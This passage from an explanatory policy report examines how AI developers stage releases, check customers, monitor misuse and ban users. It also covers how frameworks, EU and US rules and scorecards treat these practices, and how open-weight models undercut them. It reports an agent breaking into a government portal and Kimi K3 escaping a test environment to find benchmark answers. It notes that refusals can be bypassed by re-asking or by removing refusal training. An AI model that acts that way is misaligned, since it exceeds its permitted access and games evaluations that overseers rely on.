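A lower threshold is easier to justify if trained people review each case and the developer gives the police only the relevant conversations. The developer should also publish its criteria and the results of its reports, including how many were baseless. OpenAI's figure of 200 would be much more informative if readers knew how many reports had led the police to a real danger.

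Developers can also act before a case reaches that point. OpenAI announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and would be more cautious if recent chats showed warning signs. OpenAI was also working on ending conversations in which someone seemed fixated on violence. These measures avoid exposing anyone to the police, but leave potential victims without a warning.

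### Rules on paper and evidence of enforcement

| Developer | Rules on paper | Evidence of bans or other action | Reports of violent threats to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warnings, suspensions, bans and appeals | Documented, with totals | Documented in two cases |
| OpenAI | Warnings, limits, bans, appeals and a general threshold for police reports | Documented in individual cases, without a worldwide total | Documented, with a total for one quarter |
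| Google | Usage rules that allow suspension | Documented in individual cases | No public evidence |
| Microsoft | Usage rules that allow suspension | Documented, including a lawsuit | No public evidence |
| Meta and xAI | Usage rules that allow suspension | Stated | No public evidence |

Anthropic's totals show that it enforces its rules on a very large scale, but not whether it banned the right people. OpenAI's case reports explain much better why it banned particular groups, but OpenAI decides which cases to publish and has little reason to publish its mistakes. The public learned about OpenAI's decision in the Tumbler Ridge case from *The Wall Street Journal*.

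## Do safety frameworks, laws and scorecards ask for these practices?

Developers make most decisions about access and misuse themselves, as OpenAI did when it set its own threshold for telling the police about a violent user. The best-known documents on AI safety contain many instructions about testing but few about customers. Most mention monitoring in some form. Staged release, customer checks and action against abusive users usually appear only as examples of what a developer could do, if at all.

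The table compares eleven documents. "Required" means the text commits developers to the practice, and "option" means it lists the practice as a possible safeguard. The five company frameworks are 2025 editions. Companies have since revised some of them, so these rows may not match their current commitments.

| Document | Staged release | Customer checks | Monitoring of use | Action against abusive users |
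|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent; commitment II covers tracking of risk thresholds | Absent |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Absent | Option, for users who get fewer safeguards | Required for its more dangerous models | Option: contacting the police |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Absent by name | Option: "trust-based access" | Option: "usage monitoring" | Option, as part of monitoring |
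| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Absent | Option: user verification | Option | Option: account moderation |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Option | Option: sanctions screening | Option: misuse filtering | Absent |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Option: tiers of access | Option: access for trusted parties | Option: filters on requests | Named for serious events: revoking access |
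| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Option (Measure 5.1) | Option (Measure 5.1) | Required, with a choice of methods (Measure 3.5) | Absent |
| California's SB 53 | Absent | Absent | Absent; covers response to serious incidents | Absent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Absent | Absent | Absent; covers response to serious incidents | Absent |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Absent | Absent | Required for the behaviour of models (first layer) | Absent |

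The early pledges best fit the claim that headline documents overlook these practices. In July 2023, less than three months after the experts' survey closed, seven companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to red-team their models, protect unreleased weights, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and report publicly on what their models could do. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws that testing had missed. None of the commitments covered who could use a model or what would happen to people who misused it.

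Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to hold the model back if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The only monitoring the text mentions is of how close a model is to a threshold. Several companies wrote their first frameworks to meet this promise, which helps explain why the frameworks center on thresholds and treat access controls as one possible way to stay below them. No government could enforce either set of commitments.

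### What companies wrote in their own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks of severe harm. According to an appendix, OpenAI could show that malicious users won't cause such harm by demonstrating that the model reliably refuses to help them, that usage monitoring catches them before they do too much damage, or that trust-based access limits the model to people who are unlikely to misuse it. The monitoring would combine automated detection, human review and enforcement.

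The appendix offers these as illustrations, so in principle OpenAI could meet its own standard with very strong refusals alone. In practice it used all of them for GPT-6 Astra, so the framework understates what the company does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objected that the policy doesn't discuss what level of assurance would be enough. This omission is a particular problem for monitoring, because almost every developer has some monitoring, and the hard question is how much misuse it has to catch.

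The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The Future of Life Institute criticised this arrangement because the company's leadership can override the group. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave protection against misuse after release its own heading, alongside the containment of models during research.

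Anthropic's 2025 policy was firmer on monitoring. For models that needed its stronger protections, the company had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working, and review that evidence regularly. It also had to set criteria before giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and could choose vetting those users as one of its controls. This describes Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos fairly well, although Anthropic wrote the policy about a year earlier.

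Google DeepMind's framework listed monitoring, account moderation and user verification only as possible safeguards. Meta's framework named staged release as a way to prepare the outside world for a model, and mentioned screening customers against sanctions lists.

xAI's framework mentioned more of these practices than most. It described tiers of access, with the full version of a model perhaps going only to trusted partners and government agencies, and it named revoking users' access as a response to a serious event. But the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for its safety framework, and found no procedure connecting a breach of the company's thresholds to its decisions about release. There is also no public evidence that xAI vets its customers. Counting mentions would therefore put xAI ahead of Anthropic on staged release, when only Anthropic has shown that it restricts access to a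 dangerous model.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect a whole society. They can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

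Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to put appropriate safeguards in place and gives eight examples, including "staging the access to the model". A developer could do this by "limiting API access to vetted users", by widening access as monitoring results come in, or by not publishing the weights at first. Staged release and customer checks both fall under this one example, and signatories don't have to use either.

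An example can still have legal weight. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, and the safeguards have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. If testers keep breaking a model's refusals and filters, a regulator could argue that the developer had to limit access because no weaker safeguard would be enough. The Code also forbids a signatory to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, and lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling it among the possible remedies. These remedies apply to the whole model, and the measures on safeguards and monitoring don't specify when a developer should ban a customer.

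The clearest duty is in Measure 3.5, under which signatories "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring". They must gather information about a model's abilities, tendencies and effects after release, and use it to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. The Code suggests eleven methods, including collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, watching public forums, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and gathering information about breaches of usage rules. Signatories must consider the list but don't have to use every method. A developer could argue that it complies by collecting complaints and following public forums, without the account investigations that Anthropic and OpenAI carry out. Measure 5.1 likewise lists filtering requests and answers only as an example.

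The Code does require one kind of vetted access. To support monitoring, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are about as safe as an accepted reference model are exempt. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the Code's conditions. This access could help outsiders find failures that the developer missed, though evaluators would be studying the model, not its users.

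The Commission can enforce the underlying law, including against companies that haven't signed. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so it would have had only four months to establish what "appropriate" monitoring means.

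### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. Both mostly regulate what developers publish and report. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and respond to serious incidents. It doesn't require companies to stage releases, verify customers or monitor how people use their models. When a company releases a new frontier model, it has to publish any general restrictions on use, but it doesn't have to report how it enforces them.

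SB 53 could still make these practices binding indirectly, because California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework. A company that has promised to verify certain users could be penalized for not doing so. Saying that it "may" verify them is not a promise, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague. New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and allowed penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

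### Duties to report incidents

Monitoring matters more if a developer must report what it finds. The European and state rules all require this, but they differ in what triggers a report.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
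| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
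| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, the deadline runs from when a developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model directly or indirectly led to the harm. The developer has to update its report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. It also has to check sources beyond its own logs, such as police reports, news coverage and social media.

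OpenAI had recorded its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August 2026. If this counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, the five days OpenAI had to report it would have run out by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI contacted the Australian agency that ran the portal. But the report would have gone to European authorities and would not necessarily have reached that agency.

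The breach would probably not have counted under California's SB 53. The law's definition covers loss of control that injures or kills someone, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Theft of weights counts only if it leads to injury or death. The 2025 espionage campaign would probably not have counted either, so under the law, disclosing most of the misuse that developers find is voluntary.

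These rules also do little about threats from users. The Code's reporting deadline for a death starts after someone has died, and SB 53's 24-hour rule applies to danger from a critical safety incident. Neither sets a threshold for calling the police about a user who describes a planned shooting to a chatbot. Even if both had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account.

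### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The accord has four layers of controls, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of its text. In the first layer, companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models "during training and deployment", in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

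This clearly covers an agent that breaks into a government portal by itself. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording to incidents of this kind at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The accord covers misuse less clearly. A company could monitor whether its model can help with a biological weapon without checking whether any customer has asked it to. The four layers don't mention staged release, identity checks or bans. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to other developers' models through their clouds, are not among the signatories.

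The other layers concern oversight. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. In early December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
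- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is also unenforceable. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding while saying that AI companies should police themselves.

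The audits could still be valuable, because the auditors must assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which they can't judge from a test done before launch. An auditor could sample alerts, see how quickly staff dealt with them and check whether the company followed its own rules, much as auditors examine a bank's controls against money laundering. But the auditors report to the board committee, and the four layers don't require anyone to publish the findings. If companies interpret the first layer narrowly, the auditors may also look only at how models behave and not at how customers use them.

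The June executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before launch (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), so the government framework created under it may cover staged release in more detail. The framework was not public on 9 September, when advocacy groups urged Trump to publish it and objected to a confidential process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

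### What the scorecards measure

The Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute is a rough measure of which practices get public attention, and major newspapers have covered earlier editions. None of its 37 indicators has staged release, customer checks or account bans in its title. Ten concern testing. Six of these cover how companies test their models or let outsiders look for flaws, and the other four use models' scores on safety benchmarks.

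The indicators' definitions are somewhat broader than their titles. The Risk Treatment indicator covers "deployment safeguards" and "continuous monitoring throughout the AI lifecycle", so misuse monitoring can affect a company's grade. Other indicators cover fine-tuning, companies' responses to major incidents and their reports to governments. One has "monitoring" in its title but concerns models that a company uses internally. Customer checks and bans have no score of their own. The index doesn't fix the weight of each indicator within a domain, so readers can't tell how much monitoring contributed to a grade.

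These practices get more credit in the index's text than in its indicators. The text lists OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use as one of the company's three progress highlights. The introduction says developers judged some 2026 models too consequential to release without strong restrictions, but the index didn't compare how companies staged their releases.

The index bases its framework domain on criteria developed by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks. The criteria cover how precisely a company defines its safeguards for released models, how well it shows that they would be enough, and whether it looks for new risks after release. A detailed plan for staged release or identity checks could earn points under the first two. But a company could also do well with other safeguards, so a good rating doesn't show that it uses either practice. The ratings assess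 what companies have written, so a company gets little credit for banning even thousands of abusive users if it doesn't write about the bans.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose practices for which meaningful evidence exists, and concentrated on those where it could identify differences between companies. That is a good reason for leaving out customer checks, because few companies reveal much about them. It is a weaker reason for leaving out bans, because Anthropic was already publishing totals in 2025 and an index could record that other companies were not. The institute may also have wanted continuity, since it kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major incidents and military use.

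### Why testing and thresholds get more attention

A developer tests a model, compares the results with its thresholds and publishes a report at release, which is a convenient time because journalists and regulators are paying attention. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI planned to publish reports on both capabilities and safeguards with each new model. SB 53 also requires a public report at release, and the EU Code requires one for the AI Office by the time a model reaches the market, with a short extension in some cases.

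A launch report can describe how a monitoring system is supposed to work but can't show what it will catch over the next six months. Outsiders can't easily check this later, either. They can often rerun a safety benchmark through a developer's API, but the evidence on monitoring consists of private conversations. Customer checks are similarly hard to verify because an auditor would need people's identity documents, or at least a sample of the decisions based on them.

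Staged release is more visible, but only while it is happening. An index that grades a company's flagship model after general release may record the model's test results but not the weeks when only selected partners could use it.

Lawmakers may also have focused on testing because any developer can test a model and report the results, whether or not it publishes the weights. A legal duty to vet customers or monitor their use would be almost impossible to meet for a model that anyone can download. Such a duty would also involve the government in decisions about whom companies serve and how closely they monitor them, raising the same objections about privacy and exclusion as voluntary identity checks.

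The *Code of Practice for GPAI* tries to solve the timing problem by requiring signatories to keep their launch reports up to date. They have to update a report when people start using the model in materially different ways or when a serious incident occurs, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. Signatories send the full report to the AI Office but publish only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Regulators may therefore soon know much more about how well developers monitor misuse than the customers and researchers who depend on that monitoring do.

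## How far do open-weight releases undercut these practices?

Staged release, customer checks, monitoring and bans all depend on the developer or a partner running the model, so they lose most of their effect once the weights are public.

If a staged release ends with publishing the model's weights, the developer can't reverse that last stage. When GPT-4o turned out to flatter its users, OpenAI restored an earlier version in about a day, but a developer that finds a fault in published weights can only offer a corrected version and can't make anyone use it. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI drew scrutiny because its open-weight model Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By then the weights were public, so Moonshot could not withdraw the model.

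The developer can't reliably screen users either. It can ask people to identify themselves before they download the weights, but anyone it approves can pass the files on. It also can't check what data people use to fine-tune the model.

Developers cannot see how people use an open-weight model that runs on private computers. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by looking at activity on its own service. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no requests to analyse and would probably have heard of the attack only from a victim or the police.

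When people run an open-weight model themselves, they have no account that the developer can close, and they decide whether to run a safety classifier alongside the model. The weights include the developer's refusal training, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to reverse it, because when the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they could get past the refusal by asking again a few times.

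### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and tried to screen who received the weights. Researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil society groups could apply, and Meta decided case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial research.

About a week later, someone posted a link to LLaMA's weights on the online forum 4chan. By mid-March, programmers had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops, and a team at Stanford University had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins its timeline of key open-weight models with LLaMA, even though Meta had not meant the public to have it. That July, Meta made the next version, Llama 2, widely available.

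Screening has to work much better for weights than for accounts, because one person who leaks the weights can make the model permanently available to everyone. If an API customer turns out to be dishonest, the developer can close that account without affecting the others. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 1,000 approved people, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

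### What a developer can still do

A developer can offer a model through its own API before it publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026, promising the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking abilities. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

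The evaluators found that K3 was well behind the best US models at attacking software. But in one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

This is a good use of a first stage, because outsiders could measure the risk while Moonshot could still hold the weights back. However, Moonshot had already announced the release date for the weights. It may have been willing to delay if the results had been worse, but there is no public evidence of that. Eleven days is also little time to find a problem, report it to the developer and check a fix.

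A developer can also attach a licence to the weights. Kimi K3 came with a restrictive one, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence can influence a cloud company or a business with a reputation and assets to lose, but it won't deter a criminal gang, and the developer usually can't see who is breaking it.

Companies that host open models can check customers, run classifiers and close accounts, much as closed developers do. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each. That is far more than a home computer has, so most people who want to use the model have to rent chips or send their requests to a host.

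But each host decides whether to do so. Agarwal (2026) audited Kimi K3 on two services and found a filter on Moonshot's own service but none on the other company's. A customer banned by one host can move to another. Smaller models also make people less dependent on hosts over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

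### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* had again given the deadline for the weights in advance. This time, the company also tried to make the model worse at hacking before publishing them.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

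Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It gave the model the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and allowed it three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose.

| Model | Share of tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
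| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3, which suggests that much of its hacking skill comes from being good at programming. A developer would probably have to publish a much less useful model to remove that skill as well.

The test was Moonshot's own, and its results are hard to compare with others. Every task required running arbitrary code, and K3 solved a third of them. In the government evaluation, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code in 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The best US models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. Moonshot's test therefore seems considerably easier, and K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on it doesn't show that it matches the best closed models.

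Still, Moonshot published a comparison that few developers have offered and explained the principle behind its decision. The company said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

### Can people put back what a developer removes?

Removing dangerous material from training data may work better for specialised knowledge than for hacking. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text), far more than earlier methods could withstand. They did no worse on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information that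 appeared in the conversation, so a filtered model with a search tool might find much of what its developer left out.

These models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and attackers are getting better tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents could help people undo the safeguards of open-weight biology models. Those safeguards often consist of filtering the training data, and an agent might help an attacker retrain a model they could not have retrained alone.

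Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025, it tried to measure the most harm others could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges with programming tools.

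Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of these results.

This kind of test suits an irreversible release better than testing the unmodified model, because it assumes that users will remove the safeguards. Its main weakness is that its results quickly become outdated. OpenAI measured what its own researchers could do with 2025 methods, but the weights will still be available when methods improve.

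### How soon do open models catch up?

Open models can also make restrictions on closed ones less effective. The argument is that if an open model matches a restricted model six months later, the restriction has kept that capability from attackers for at most six months. By this reasoning, a restriction achieves less when open models are closer behind.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models trail closed ones in general ability. For each open model, he counted the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well on the same index to the release of the open model's weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from the United States, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

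Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI have made similar comparisons, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) does for a Chinese model released in June.

| Ability | Evaluator | Open model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| General | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| General | Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
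| General | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Epoch AI's averages conflict on whether open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general, so the choice of tests and models matters. AISI found that the cyber gap, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed.

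The true gaps may be larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but they can't easily tune it to questions they have never seen.

A general score can hide how far a model trails in cyberattack ability. By such a score, Raschka put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind leading models when its weights came out. But on ExploitBench it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that one reason is Anthropic's classifiers, which block answers about advanced attacks. If Moonshot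 trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, as the US government alleges, K3 would have learned little about such attacks from them.

If that explanation is right, restricting a closed model can slow the open models that would replace it. The claim that a restriction provides only a fixed delay holds only if rivals catch up equally fast whatever the closed developer does.

None of these evaluations measured the gap between open models and the frontier in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cyber results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. On a test of graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. Open models therefore seem close to the frontier in scientific knowledge,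 but a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen.

### What the delay is worth

Open models did not cut short the restricted stages of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the public access to models of similar strength within 63 days, before an open model was likely to catch up. The smallest gap in the table is slightly longer than 63 days.

Open models matter more for lasting restrictions, such as Fable 5's classifiers and the vetting for Mythos 5. If open models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, one would have matched Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro don't show whether that happened. AISI had cautioned that past gaps don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

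A gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models can still be valuable. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, and Project Glasswing was also meant to give defenders that time.

But an open model can be dangerous without matching the frontier. When Firefox's programmers fix a security flaw, the repair can be public before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. In these cases, defenders would gain more from delivering updates faster than from a longer head start with a closed model.

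Open models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

### The case for open weights

People who publish weights deliberately give up control, and for many uses that is the benefit. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company or trust that company's data retention rules. Businesses that objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would have avoided it with an open model.

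A company that has downloaded an open model also can't lose access to it, as customers did with Fable 5 in June 2026 and will with their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 in January 2027. A company outside the United States that depends on an American model has to consider what the US government might do next, but a copy of the weights on its own computers will keep working.

Open weights also help independent researchers, who can examine how a model works internally, alter it and repeat each other's experiments without the developer's permission. Outsiders can usually study closed models only through the developer's interface. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 to test it on its own servers.

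Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, argues in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models provide competition. In September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index and cost 60% as much. The report also describes uses that large companies have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava diseases offline.

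These examples are strong arguments against a general ban on open weights, which Mozilla reports that Washington debated and declined in the summer of 2026. They are less relevant to the most capable models, because a phone app for cassava doesn't need a model that can write software exploits. A rule aimed only at models with dangerous capabilities would not affect most of these uses, but it would still affect researchers and businesses that want control over how they use the strongest models.

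The argument that open weights help defenders does apply to powerful models. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old, neglected systems. Most of these organisations would never have been invited to use Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. According to the article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more.

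Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals, which may not have the staff to use any model, whereas Hugging Face has many AI specialists. Both attackers and defenders can use an open model, but it most helps those who can put it to use quickly.

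### How much risk does a release add?

Defenders of openness also argue that critics should compare a release with what people can already get. If a criminal can find the same help in an existing model, they say, releasing another changes little. This seems the right comparison to make, but the result depends heavily on what one compares the new model with.

According to Maier, Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But the public versions of those models come with classifiers, monitoring and the risk of a ban. When CAISI and AISI measured what the best US models could do, they switched off such outer safeguards, but a criminal can't. For someone planning an attack, a somewhat weaker model that never reports or refuses anything may be more useful than a stronger one that does.

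Other open models are therefore a better comparison. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher than K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's test, so by that measure K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download. Without Moonshot's filtering, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash, so the filtering looks more worthwhile than the 9.5-point drop suggests.

If each developer only has to stay level with the last open release, open models can become very dangerous without any single release adding much. On Moonshot's test, its open models' score rose from 33.3% to 81% in just over three months. A fixed limit on open models' capabilities would avoid this problem, but someone would have to set it and persuade developers in several countries to respect it.

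The White House's voluntary vetting does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web. In October, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict AI tools that find vulnerabilities, but it is unclear from Baptista's report whether a general-purpose model with those skills would be covered.

The experts surveyed in 2023 were also less united on open-sourcing than on most subjects. Seven of the 51 respondents (13.7%) disagreed that AGI labs should not open-source powerful models unless they could show that doing so was safe enough. Only two disagreed with staged deployment and one with monitoring. The survey didn't record their reasons, but people who value openness may have thought that critics should have to prove the danger, rather than developers having to prove safety.

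### Why do known offenders still use closed models?

Many serious offenders still use Claude and ChatGPT, which suggests that open models have not made controls on closed ones pointless. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude Code, and the Russian and Iranian influence operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 used ChatGPT. These users accepted the risk of detection, presumably because closed models were better or easier to use.

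This is some evidence that access controls still matter, but the sample is badly skewed. Anthropic and OpenAI can report only on people who use their services, so their figures leave out anyone who runs only open models. A victim may also never learn which model an attacker used. OpenAI learned of the Chinese operators it says prefer open-weight models only because they also used ChatGPT.

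## How far does commercial pressure undercut these practices?

Competition and the need for revenue could lead a company to launch too early, drop checks that deter customers, promise business clients privacy that limits monitoring, enforce its rules less strictly against large accounts, or employ too few people to carry out these practices. The table gives the clearest case of each, because general complaints about a race between developers aren't evidence that any of this has happened.

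"Shown" means a company made a decision that put a practice at risk, and there is good evidence of a commercial reason. "Plausible" means the effect or the reason is uncertain. "Contradicted" means companies have done the opposite.

| Pressure | Clearest case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
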